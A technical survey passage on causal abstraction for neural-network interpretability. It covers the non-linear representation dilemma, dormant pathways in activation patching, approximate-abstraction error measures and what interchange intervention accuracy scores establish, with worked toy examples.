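$$E = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad Z = E \land x_1.$$

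This also computes AND, though the network contains nothing that looks like an equality check. But there are only four natural hidden states, and an unrestricted map can label them however we like. We give each a label made up of the values of $E$ and $x_1$:

| Input | Label $(E, x_1)$ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(0,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | $(0,0)$ | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 1 |

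Patching $E$ on base $(1,0)$ from source $(0,0)$ changes the label from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$. The map converts this label into the hidden state of the input $(1,1)$, and the network outputs 1. The algorithm also outputs 1, since $E$ and $x_1$ are both 1. The network and the algorithm agree on the other 15 pairs as well. The map performs the entire equality check, both when it attaches the labels and when it converts them back.

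In larger networks, the second assumption lets the map label each input's activations without conflicts. Patching can produce a label that belongs to no input. In that case, the third assumption ensures that some pattern of activations gives the required output.

The fourth assumption is restrictive for small networks. In the example's two-step algorithm, $S$ affects $T$, which then affects the output. But the network has only one hidden layer and a single output unit, and coordinates within a layer cannot affect each other. So no layer-by-layer map can make that algorithm an abstraction of the network.

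### Alignments with untrained models

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find one, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: the identity, which leaves neurons as they are, with a search for the best groups of neurons; rotations (strictly, orthogonal matrices, which may also reflect); and *reversible networks*, non-linear neural networks with an exact inverse. They used two tasks, hierarchical equality and *indirect object identification*. In the second, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to" with "Ann". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names.

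| Task and network | Map | Accuracy after patching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equality, trained network | identity | generally the lowest |
| Equality, trained network | rotation | falls sharply in the third layer |
| Equality, trained network | reversible | near-perfect in all three layers |
| Equality, random weights | reversible | over 80% in the first layer |
| Names, Pythia with random weights | reversible | 100% at every size tested |
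| Names, Pythia 410M during training | rotation | close to perfect only at the end |
| Names, Pythia 410M during training | reversible, 8 layers | near-perfect throughout |

The equality rows cover the algorithms that compute one or both equalities. The algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, since the identity seems to be present in the activations.

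The Pythia language models used here have 31 to 410 million parameters. The 410M model starts to learn the names task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the larger reversible maps align the algorithm with it from step zero. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the algorithm can still be aligned with them, though less accurately after training than before.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also show a gap in the test. If base and source are the same input, patching under any invertible map leaves the model's ordinary answer unchanged. For a model with random weights, that answer is often wrong, while the algorithm's is right. Accuracy can reach 100% only because the tested pairs leave out such cases. If the allowed interventions include the null intervention, the algorithm isn't an abstraction of the random model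 under any map that preserves inputs and outputs. Adding unpatched runs to the test would detect this failure, but it would not help with a network that solves the task.

### Restricting the maps

Sutter and colleagues call the problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if all maps are allowed, success is uninformative. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

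*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), led by Thomas Icard, gives the most direct reply, which is philosophical. It makes the definition relative to a stated class $\mathcal C$ of translations. The theorem then resembles an old argument by the philosophers Putnam and Searle that, on a naive definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. Icard and his co-authors largely accept this conclusion. They keep the permissive notion as a minimal account of implementation, because a map that passes does give control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But the map may lack explanatory value. A good explanation should predict behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do that.

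I find this persuasive as a diagnosis, though it concedes the word "implements" rather cheaply.

Sutter and colleagues' own data support the emphasis on new inputs. Their maps scored well on held-out pairs drawn from the same names, but test accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names. Icard and his co-authors slightly overstate the result when they say that even reversible networks could not learn the required maps, because that was true only of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity.

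*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the maps themselves to linear ones that never lengthen a vector, so a map cannot succeed by amplifying a weak signal in the activations. DAS searches for a map that fits one particular algorithm, whereas Zaghw and colleagues start from an abstraction that already holds and ask which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve it. For example, recoding each group of activations separately with an invertible map preserves the abstraction because it moves no information between groups.

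The case for linear maps is partly empirical. Many studies have found usable variables with them, and Icard and his co-authors knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to store a causal variable non-linearly. But there are examples in small recurrent networks.

A linear change of coordinates can also work where every rotation fails. In the AND network, no rotation fits the algorithm that uses the equality check. On base $(1,0)$ with source $(0,0)$, patching one rotated coordinate can raise the sum of the decoded values to at most 1.21, and the output unit needs 2. The slanted coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2 - x_1$ fit the algorithm perfectly. If we patch the difference and keep $x_1$, the sum is twice the base's $x_1$ plus the source's difference, which equals 2 exactly when the base has $x_1 = 1$ and the source's inputs are equal.

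Another option is to limit how much information the map can contribute. Sutter and colleagues point to methods from the older debate about probes, where a powerful probe could also memorise its answers. One can check how well the same kind of map fits arbitrary labels, plot accuracy against complexity, or use *minimum description length*, which counts the information needed to specify the answers using the map. A map that amounts to a lookup table would score badly. The arbitrary-label check has already been applied to causal abstraction, but researchers working on probes never settled on one of these measures.

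### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that even a patch along a single direction can mislead. Suppose a layer has a *disconnected* direction, which varies between inputs but has no downstream effect, and a *dormant* direction, which could change the output but stays constant across inputs. A patch along the diagonal between them transfers part of the difference in the disconnected direction to the dormant one. The output then changes as if the patch had overwritten a variable.

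Their toy network has three hidden units, $H_1 = x$, $H_2 = 0$ and $H_3 = x$, and the output $2H_2 + H_3$. With base 1 and source 5, patching along the diagonal of $H_1$ and $H_2$ changes the hidden state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output is then 5, the same as if the input had been replaced, even though only $H_3$ carries the input's value to the output in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 on the names task, in a layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. They consider it implausible that so many layers contain pairs of variables that cancel exactly. They also found a direction in the residual stream that does seem to carry the position of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

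In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing its disconnected part and checking whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to $H_3$, which both sides accept as a genuine carrier. Removing the disconnected part lowers the output after the patch from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject $H_3$ too.

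The arithmetic supports Wu and colleagues' case more strongly than they report, since the suspicious diagonal keeps an output of 2.6, which is better than $H_3$. This result depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to unit length, as they note the original code does, makes both patches give 5 again. They expected rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger. In this toy network, the test cannot separate the good direction from the bad one with or without rescaling.

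Their objection to the GPT-2 result is simpler. The patches in the suspect layers produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they conclude that the search found no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patch shifted the gap between the two names' scores, and that gap can change a lot without changing the answer.

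The example network outputs $L_T + L_S - R$ and has a dormant pathway through the difference $L_S - R$. This difference is 0 on every input in ordinary runs, but changing it changes the output. Changing $L_S$ and $R$ by the same amount has no effect on the output, although both vary with $a + b$. Patching $L_S$ alone combines these two kinds of change in equal parts, so all 64 successful patches of $L_S$ worked through the dormant difference.

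Whether to call this an illusion depends on the claim. The patches show what the output would be if someone set $L_S$, which is all that the abstraction $O = S + c$ describes. They do not show that $L_S$ carries the sum to the output in an ordinary run. A definition that compares states under interventions supports only the first claim, even if the direction is chosen more carefully.

### Activations that no input produces

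Patching usually produces a state unlike any natural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that if a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, taking one coordinate from one state and the other from another can produce a state at a distance of $r\sqrt 2$ from the centre. Among the shapes they consider, only boxes aligned with the coordinates avoid the problem. They also tested three common methods, including a version of DAS, and in each case the patched states differed from natural ones more than natural states differ from one another.

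This is harmless if the difference lies in directions that later layers ignore. But Grant and colleagues note that it may still matter for claims about individual units. In the toy network, patching $H_3$ gives $(1,0,5)$ and patching the diagonal gives $(3,2,1)$. Neither state occurs naturally, but both give the same output as the natural state $(5,0,5)$. The output arrives through $H_3$, as usual, in the first patched state, but mostly through $H_2$ in the second.

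Their example of a harmful case has three hidden units and two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B state makes the network classify it as A. For one of the two B states, this works only by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes the A classification. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mixture is the midpoint of two A states, and the network would not classify that midpoint as A in any case. The same patch can also have delayed effects. In an extended version of the network, a context signal normally too weak to matter changes the patched output to a third class.

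As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS. It pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states in which the high-level variables have the values that the patch should produce. This requires that some input produces that combination of values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In synthetic tests, alignments with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance only lowers the risk of hidden pathways.

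*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automates a related check. It fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation if its *Mahalanobis distance* (distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations) exceeds 2. Taken literally, this threshold is far too low for wide layers, because a typical natural activation in 768 dimensions already has a distance of about 28. Setting the threshold from held-out natural activations would make more sense.

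### What to state about the maps

A distributed result is a claim that some map in a certain class makes the algorithm fit, so the claim is indefinite until the class is specified. This means specifying whether linear maps had to be rotations, or how deep and wide reversible networks were, along with the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. If the researcher tried several of these options and kept the best, the class includes everything they tried.

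The reader also needs to know how easily that class of maps fits something it should not. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights gives one baseline, and searching the trained network for a rival algorithm gives another. If these baselines score as high as the main result, that result does not support any claim about what training produced. The test inputs should differ from those used to fit the map in a way that matters for the task, such as containing new names, and the test should include unpatched runs.

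A high score under these conditions supports the claim that setting these coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts, on inputs of the kind tested. Claiming that the network also uses the coordinates in its ordinary runs requires showing that the patches do not work through a dormant pathway. Which algorithm a network implements can also depend on the class of maps allowed. When only rotations are allowed, the AND network implements an algorithm that copies its inputs and combines them, but not one that checks whether they are equal. It implements both algorithms if every invertible linear map is allowed.

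## Approximate abstraction and its error measures

Every relation in the previous sections either holds or fails, and a single mismatched patch makes it fail. Trained networks rarely pass such a test, and no location passed in the 2021 BERT experiments. *Approximate abstraction* instead uses an error that measures how far the network and the algorithm disagree. This error can be computed in several ways, and an algorithm that looks nearly right by one measure can look badly wrong by another.

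### The largest disagreement

Beckers and colleagues start from a distance $d$ between high-level states, which is zero only when the two states are identical. They keep the other conditions of τ-abstraction but relax the requirement that outcomes agree, and define the error as

$$d_\tau(M_L, M_H) = \min_{\tau_U}\; \max_{i,\,u}\; d\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big).$$

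Here $i$ ranges over the allowed low-level interventions, $u$ over the low-level contexts, and $\tau_U$ over the surjective maps from low-level to high-level contexts. For each $\tau_U$, we compute the largest distance, over all $i$ and $u$, between the endpoints of the two routes through the diagram. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error $\alpha$ if the smallest of these distances over all $\tau_U$ is at most $\alpha$.

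The error is zero exactly when τ-abstraction holds. Beckers and colleagues assume finitely many variables and values, so some context map attains the minimum error. If that minimum is 0, every distance under that map is 0, so the two routes give identical states for every input and every allowed intervention, which is the remaining condition for τ-abstraction. Conversely, if τ-abstraction holds, its own context map makes every distance 0.

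The argument requires a distance that covers the whole state. Beckers and colleagues also suggest weighting the variables by importance, with weight 0 for those a researcher doesn't care about. With zero weights, the distance between two different states can be 0, so zero error no longer implies τ-abstraction. If we patch only $L_S$ in the example network and compare only outputs, the two-step algorithm has zero error, although its value for $T$ is often wrong.

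The choice of context map can matter a lot for networks, although Beckers and colleagues minimise over context maps because they think the choice "does not play a major role". Suppose a network outputs its binary input $x$ and the algorithm outputs $1 - x$. The algorithm is wrong on both inputs, but a context map that swaps them reduces the error to 0. Exact τ-abstraction has the same problem. A network's inputs usually have a fixed meaning, so it is safer to fix the context map before measuring anything.

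### Random inputs

If the inputs have a probability distribution $P$, one can take the expected distance over inputs instead of the largest:

$$\max_i\; \sum_u P(u)\; d\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big).$$

This is the expected error under the worst intervention. The minimum now runs over context maps that turn the low-level input distribution into the high-level one.

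If this expected error is 0, the two models agree on every input with positive probability, so their distributions match under every allowed intervention. Beckers and colleagues also claim the converse, but the coin and switch from the section on exact transformations is a counterexample. Its distributions match under every intervention, but no single context map fits both the runs with the switch on and the runs with it off, so the expected error for the worst intervention is 1. The expected error is stricter than a comparison of distributions because it compares the models run by run.

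Someone who can tolerate small errors but not large ones may prefer to measure the probability that the distance is at least some threshold $\beta$, again for the worst intervention.

Beckers and colleagues also define a version for high-level interventions that can be carried out in many low-level ways. Setting a room to 70°F could mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but people using a heater and a fan don't do that. An *intervention distribution* gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a given high-level intervention. The error is then an expectation over these ways as well as over inputs, and the maximum is only over high-level interventions.

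In the example network, one can set $S$ and $T$ by patching only $L_S$ and $L_T$, or by also patching $R$ from the same source. Both are the same high-level intervention, since the state map drops $R$. If $L_S$ gets the value 0 and $R$ is left alone, the expected output error is 1. If $R is patched too, $L_S$ and $R$ cancel and the output is always right. A researcher who patches $R$ half the time therefore gets an expected error of 0.5 for this intervention, with the same network and algorithm.

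### Distance, weighting and statistic

Geiger and colleagues separate the choices more cleanly in their journal paper. Their approximate transformation is

$$\mathbb{S}_{\,i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\Big(\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)\big),\; \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ compares two high-level states, $\mathbb{P}$ weights the interventions, and the statistic $\mathbb{S}$ turns the resulting spread of values into one number. Inputs count as interventions here, so $\mathbb{P}$ covers inputs and patches together. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean.

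One has to check whether a higher score means a better or worse match. Geiger and colleagues call $\mathrm{Sim}$ a "distance" function, but they also say that a model qualifies as an approximate abstraction if its score is *above* a cutoff. That makes sense if $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures accuracy, but if it measures distance, the cutoff has to be an upper limit.

In the paper's example, the error is a distance. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of 10. If the state map rounds every number down to a multiple of 10, the high-level sum is right when the last digits add up to less than 10 and is 10 too small otherwise. (The map printed in the paper takes the remainder instead, which does not give multiples of 10 but gives the same errors.) Of the 100 pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, so the mean error is 4.5 if all pairs are equally likely.

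No input has an error of 4.5. The median error is 0, the maximum is 10, and the model is exactly right 55% of the time. All of these are valid values of $\mathbb{S}$ for the same data.

The weighting of interventions deserves as much attention. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* weights all interventions equally by default, but equal weight could mean equal weight for each vote total or for each pattern of votes. In the voting example, with its groups of 33 voters, suppose the high-level model is wrong only if a whole group votes yes. If we draw the total at random from 0 to 33 and then pick votes to match, one draw in 34 reveals the mistake on average. If we flip a coin for each vote, it takes about 8.6 billion draws on average. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two ways of sampling. Both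 give zero error for the same set of valid abstractions, but the nonzero errors can differ. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) also combines errors over environments in one way and over interventions in another.

The weighting also determines whether unaligned neurons count toward the error. Méloux and colleagues propose a *causal abstraction error* that sometimes overwrites the variables an explanation leaves out, because declaring them irrelevant is an empirical claim. They compared over thirty measures on simulated systems, including a gas, a predator–prey model and the MOS 6502 processor. In six further experiments, each built around one subtle flaw, only the versions of their error that also overwrite unaligned variables detected all six flaws, while the versions without this test missed two.

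In the example network, the smaller algorithm $O = S + c$ is exact under every patch of $L_S$, but its mean output error is 0.75 for patches of $R$ and about 0.94 for patches of $L_T$. Weighting all three kinds of patch equally raises its mean error from 0 to 0.56. In one of the six experiments, however, this test also raised the error of the valid explanation, which made the invalid one harder to tell apart from it.

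### Scores for the example network

The next example uses the full two-step algorithm, with $T = S + c$ and $O = T$. We fix the input map to the identity and give equal weight to patching $S$, $T$, or both from one source, over all ordered pairs of base and source, which makes 192 cases. In the right-hand column, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in $S$, $T$ and $O$.

| Measure | Output only | $S$, $T$ and $O$ |
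| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | 152 of 192 (79.2%) | 112 of 192 (58.3%) |
| Mean error | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Expected error, worst intervention | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of an error of at least 1, worst intervention | 75% | 75% |
| Largest error | 2 | 2 |

Every output error comes from the joint patch, where the network's output differs from the algorithm's by the difference between $a+b$ in the source and in the base. This difference averages 0.75 over all pairs, and including the two single patches, which have no output error, lowers the average to 0.25. The worst interventions fix $L_S$ at 0 or 2 along with $L_T$. Their expected error is 1 instead of 0.75 because the source value is fixed and only the base varies.

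When both $S$ and $T$ are set, the algorithm's output doesn't depend on its input, so replacing the fixed input map with another context map couldn't reduce either the expected error for the worst intervention or the largest error.

It is hard to tell from the table whether this is a good algorithm for the network. The output only ranges from 0 to 3 in ordinary runs, so we learn very little from a prediction that may be off by 2, even though the accuracy of 79% and mean error of 0.25 seem respectable.

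To find where an algorithm is exact, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for sets of inputs in which every pair is interchange-consistent, meaning that swaps between the two inputs match the algorithm for every high-level variable. The eight inputs here fall into three such sets, with two, four and two members, according to whether $a + b$ is 0, 1 or 2. The abstraction is exact on each set, but a swap of $L_S$ within a set writes in the value that was already there, so these patches test nothing about $S$.

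### Comparing distributions

A separate line of work compares whole distributions, as exact transformations do, and measures the error between them. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, use the *interventional consistency error*, which goes back to Rischel's 2020 work. For each pair of disjoint sets of high-level variables, one intervenes on the first set and compares the distributions of the second obtained by the two routes. The overall error is the largest over all pairs. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses the same worst-case rule.

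The comparison uses the *Jensen-Shannon distance*. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$, it is

$$D_{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}.$$

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

When an intervention in the example network sets $L_S$ to 0 and $L_T$ to $t$, the algorithm outputs $t$ with certainty, while the network outputs $t$, $t-1$ or $t-2$ with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The Jensen-Shannon distance between these output distributions is 0.74, and no other intervention gives a larger distance.

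This distance would also be 0.74 if the wrong outputs were $t - 100$ and $t - 200$, because it ignores how far apart the values are. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces it with the *Wasserstein-2 distance*, which multiplies each amount of probability moved by the square of the distance it moves, adds the results, and takes the square root. Here it is $\sqrt{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4} \approx 1.22$. It is never smaller than the difference between the two means, which is 1 in this example.

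Both distances are 0 for the coin and switch because neither distance pairs up individual runs. A distance of 0 can mislead even for questions about averages. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues study an agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward, and show that the best low-level action need not map to the best high-level one. For instance, suppose the state map turns rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 into 0, 0.1 and 1, which keeps their order. At the low level, a safe action that always earns 0.5 beats a gamble that earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. At the high level, the safe action earns 0.1 and the gamble still averages 0.4, so the ranking reverses even though the distributions match exactly.

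### Zero error from a trivial model

All these measures are zero for a high-level model with one variable that can take only one value. The model has only one possible state, so it matches every network under every intervention. Less extreme cases are probably more common. Whenever a researcher merges values or drops variables, the measures no longer count some mismatches, and the error tends to fall.

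Zennaro and colleagues encounter this problem in a model of smoking, tar and lung cancer. A simplified model with only smoking and health has a consistency error of about 0.385. A model with a single variable has an error of 0 but carries no information.

The most direct measure of information loss compares distributions at the low level. To compute it, one maps a low-level intervention up, runs the high-level model, and maps the result back down by spreading each high-level value's probability evenly over the low-level values it stands for. The loss is the distance between this distribution and the one the low-level model gives directly. It is never smaller than the consistency error for the same intervention.

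If we merge the example network's three hidden units into one variable with a single possible value, and do the same to the output, the consistency error is 0. But mapped back down to the network, this model gives equal probability to each of the eight possible outputs from −2 to 5, while the network gives only one output when its hidden units are fixed. The information loss is about 0.85. For the algorithm $O = S + D$ from the section on τ-abstraction, the consistency error and the information loss in predicting the output from the hidden units are both 0.

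In a simulated health study, Zennaro and colleagues show that consistency and low information loss can conflict. They fitted one simplified model for each aim. For non-smokers, the model fitted for consistency gave a health index of 1 with probability 0.600, against 0.607 in the detailed model. The model fitted for low loss did worse, with 0.498 against 0.413. When they mapped the results back down to predict car accidents among smokers, the low-loss model came closer to the detailed model's 0.766, giving 0.680 where the consistent model gave 0.341.

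A trivial model can also have low information loss. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) gives an example using an earlier version of the measure. A proper abstraction with zero error has a loss of about 0.44, while the single-variable model has a lower loss of 0.37. Changing a distribution in the abstracted model reduces that model's loss to 0.24. A low error or loss is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the score of the most trivial model available.

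### Combining errors

Approximations often come in steps. A researcher may find an algorithm that fits the network exactly and then simplify the algorithm, or simplify the network first and then explain the simplified version. Beckers and colleagues show that these two orders behave differently.

An exact τ-abstraction $M_H$ of the network gives exactly the states that $\tau$ maps the network's runs to. So if a second algorithm $M_H'$ has the same variables but different equations, and its predictions are always within $\alpha$ of those of $M_H$, then $M_H'$ is an approximate abstraction of the network with error at most $\alpha$.

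The example network fits this pattern. The algorithm with $T = a + b + c$ and $O = T + S - (a+b)$ is exact for all settings of the aligned neurons. The two-step algorithm uses the same variables, and its output differs from the exact algorithm's by at most 2. So the error of 2 in the table is also the distance between two readable algorithms. In this case, we know that the approximation leaves out the direct effect of $S$ on the output.

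In the other order, the simplified network is always within $\alpha$ of the real one, and the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the simplified network. The algorithm's error relative to the real network is then at most $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which the state map stretches the distance between the two networks' states. This factor can be large. For example, if a classifier's top two scores are 0.001 apart, moving one by slightly more than 0.001 can change the predicted class. If the distance between the two classes is 1 at the high level, $k$ is nearly 1,000.

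*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which concerns replacing parts of a network with simpler mechanisms, handles this by tracking the *margin*, the lead of the top score over the next one in the patched network. If no score moves by more than $\epsilon$, a lead of more than $2\epsilon$ survives. Hence

$$\Pr[\text{different class}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{margin} \le 2\epsilon] + \Pr[\text{some score moves by more than } \epsilon].$$

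If the margin is at most 0.2 in 3% of patched runs, and some score moves by more than 0.1 in 1% of them, then the two models disagree on the class in at most 4% of runs.

Beckers and colleagues give two examples of approximate abstractions that do not result from two such steps. If every approximate abstraction did, each step could be studied separately.

In one example, the low-level variables $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all 0 unless an intervention sets them, and the state map keeps only $A \oplus B$ and $B \oplus C$. The high-level model says that both are 0. The allowed interventions set $A$ or $B$, and each corresponds to no intervention at the high level. Setting $B$ to 1 changes both high-level variables to 1, so the abstraction has an error. To make the high-level model exact by changing the low-level equations, $A$ and $B$ would have to stay equal under every allowed intervention. Setting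 $B$ would then have to change $A$, and setting $A$ would have to change $B$, but these models do not allow such loops.

In the other counterexample, the high-level model merges $X_1$ and $X_3$ from a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ into one variable. This creates the same kind of loop as grouping neurons from a network's first and third layers, so no loop-free high-level model can be exact.

The second case has a constructive state map. Beckers and colleagues prove that, for such maps, one can always repair the low-level equations efficiently instead. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the repaired model is close to the network or a network of the same kind. To make the two-step algorithm exact, we could change the example network to $L_T = L_S + c$ and $o = L_T$. But then one hidden unit feeds another in the same layer, which the original architecture does not permit.

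The total error of a series of abstractions should also be no larger than the sum of the errors of its steps, but some measures don't guarantee this. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give an example with two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. They remove the influence of one, then of the other, and measure the error by KL divergence with both machines at their highest setting. The steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the total error is 1.52. The temperature is above the lowest reading in 39% of cases in the original model and in about 1% in the final one. (The paper prints 0.01% for the final model, but its formulas give 1.2%.) With KL divergence, the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the errors of both steps are arbitrarily small.

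The Jensen-Shannon distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the combined error of two steps is at most the sum of their individual errors. With Rischel and Weichwald's own measure, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and their combined error is 0.37.

They also object to the approach of Beckers and colleagues because it requires a distance between high-level states. To choose one, a researcher must decide how much each variable matters just after inventing the variables. A researcher who knows the purpose well enough to choose could test the model on that purpose directly. The objection seems strong for intermediate variables such as $S$ and $T$, but it is weaker for a network's outputs, where the task often determines which mistakes are serious.

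### What a worst-case bound supports

A worst-case error of $\alpha$ means that, for every input and every allowed intervention, the network's state, mapped to the high level, lies within $\alpha$ of the algorithm's prediction. One can therefore use the algorithm to answer a counterfactual question about a single case, with an error of at most $\alpha$. For example, if the distance is the difference between two scores, and the algorithm predicts a score more than $\alpha$ above some cutoff, then the patched network's score is also above the cutoff. This holds even if someone chooses the input and patch to break the prediction, as long as both are among the inputs and interventions over which the error was measured.

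An average error supports none of this. If the mean error is 0.25, at most an eighth of the cases, by weight, can have an error of 2 or more. (In the example network, 8 of 192 do.) But the mean doesn't identify those cases, and the limit holds only for the weighting used to compute it. Someone who always patches $S$ and $T$ together will find a mean error of 0.75, three times the reported mean. A worst-case bound holds under any weighting, because no average over the same cases can exceed the maximum.

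But a worst-case bound is hard to establish, because sampling shows only that the worst-case error is at least as large as the largest error found so far. Méloux and colleagues measured how many patches it takes to detect a rare mistake. They used transformers compiled from a program that ranks the tokens in a sequence, and an incorrect algorithm that fails only if the first token is the smallest. For sequences of length $\ell$ this happens once in $\ell$ cases, and the number of patches needed for reliable detection grew in proportion to $\ell$. A 95% chance of hitting a mistake that affects a fraction $p$ of cases takes about $3/p$ random patches. After 3,000 patches without a mismatch, one can be fairly confident that mismatches occur in fewer than one case in a thousand under the same sampling, but the errors in those cases could be of any size.

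The worst-case error can also be uninformative when the allowed set includes too many interventions. If $L_S$ can be set to any real number, a joint patch can push the example network's output arbitrarily far from the algorithm's, so the worst-case error is infinite even though the mean error over swaps between actual inputs is still 0.25.

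## What an interchange intervention accuracy score establishes

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts, is a special case of an approximate transformation. Geiger and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{\,i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Out}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_i))\big) = \mathrm{Out}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M^*_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]\Big].$$

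$\mathrm{Out}$ selects the output variables, and $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. The intervention $i$ fixes both the base input and the patched activations. With one aligned variable and $N$ equally likely inputs, IIA is the number of ordered pairs of base and source for which the equation holds, divided by $N^2$.

The score compares only outputs, averages over a distribution $\mathbb{P}$ that the researcher chooses, and covers only activations that some input produces. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy, measured against the algorithm's answers.

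### What a report has to state

A reader can't interpret the score without knowing:

1. which inputs the researcher paired, and whether the test left out any kind of pair;
2. whether each patch set one variable or several, and from how many sources;
3. which variables the researcher compared after the patch;
4. how the researcher chose the alignment, how many candidates there were, and whether the reported pairs helped to choose it.

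The choice of pairs can change the score substantially. In the example network, jointly patching $L_S$ and $L_T$ from one source scores 37.5% over all pairs, but 100% if the test includes only pairs with the same $a+b$.

A related problem is that many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. In the equality task with three shapes, swapping the variable for the first pair of shapes leaves the algorithm's answer the same in five cases out of nine, so neurons with no effect on the output would score 56% in a network that solves the task. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues called a pair of inputs *impactful* if the swap changes the algorithm's output. They computed their success rates from impactful pairs, on which neurons with no effect score 0%.

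"Interchange intervention accuracy" refers to more than one quantity. *Bucketing the Good Apples* counts an input pair as a success only if the swaps work for every high-level variable. If two variables each pass on 90% of pairs and their failures are independent, this score is 81%, while the average over swaps is 90%.

### When 100% is a proof

A perfect score can prove interchange abstraction, Lorenz and Tull's name for constructive abstraction restricted to values that real inputs produce. It does so under three conditions:

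1. The researcher has run every case, meaning every base, every set of high-level variables and every combination of sources.
2. The alignment is well defined. No two inputs give a group of neurons the same activations while giving its variable different values.
3. No intermediate variable affects another, in the network or in the algorithm. If one does, the researcher must also read the downstream group after each patch and compare its value with the algorithm's.

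Under these conditions, the complete states of the two models match after a patch. The patch sets some variables to matching values in both models. The other intermediate variables keep their base values because nothing upstream of them has changed, and those values match because the alignment comes from the same runs. The outputs match because every case passed.

Without joint patches, interactions between variables can go unnoticed, as they do in the example network.

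An ill-defined alignment can also get a perfect score. Suppose a network stores $h = a \oplus b$ and outputs $h \oplus c$, while the algorithm stores $S = a + b$ and outputs 1 if $S + c$ is odd. All 64 swaps of $h$ give the predicted output. But $h$ is 0 on both $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, while $S$ is 0 on the first and 2 on the second, so the activations don't determine $S$. Merging the values 0 and 2 of $S$ fixes the abstraction.

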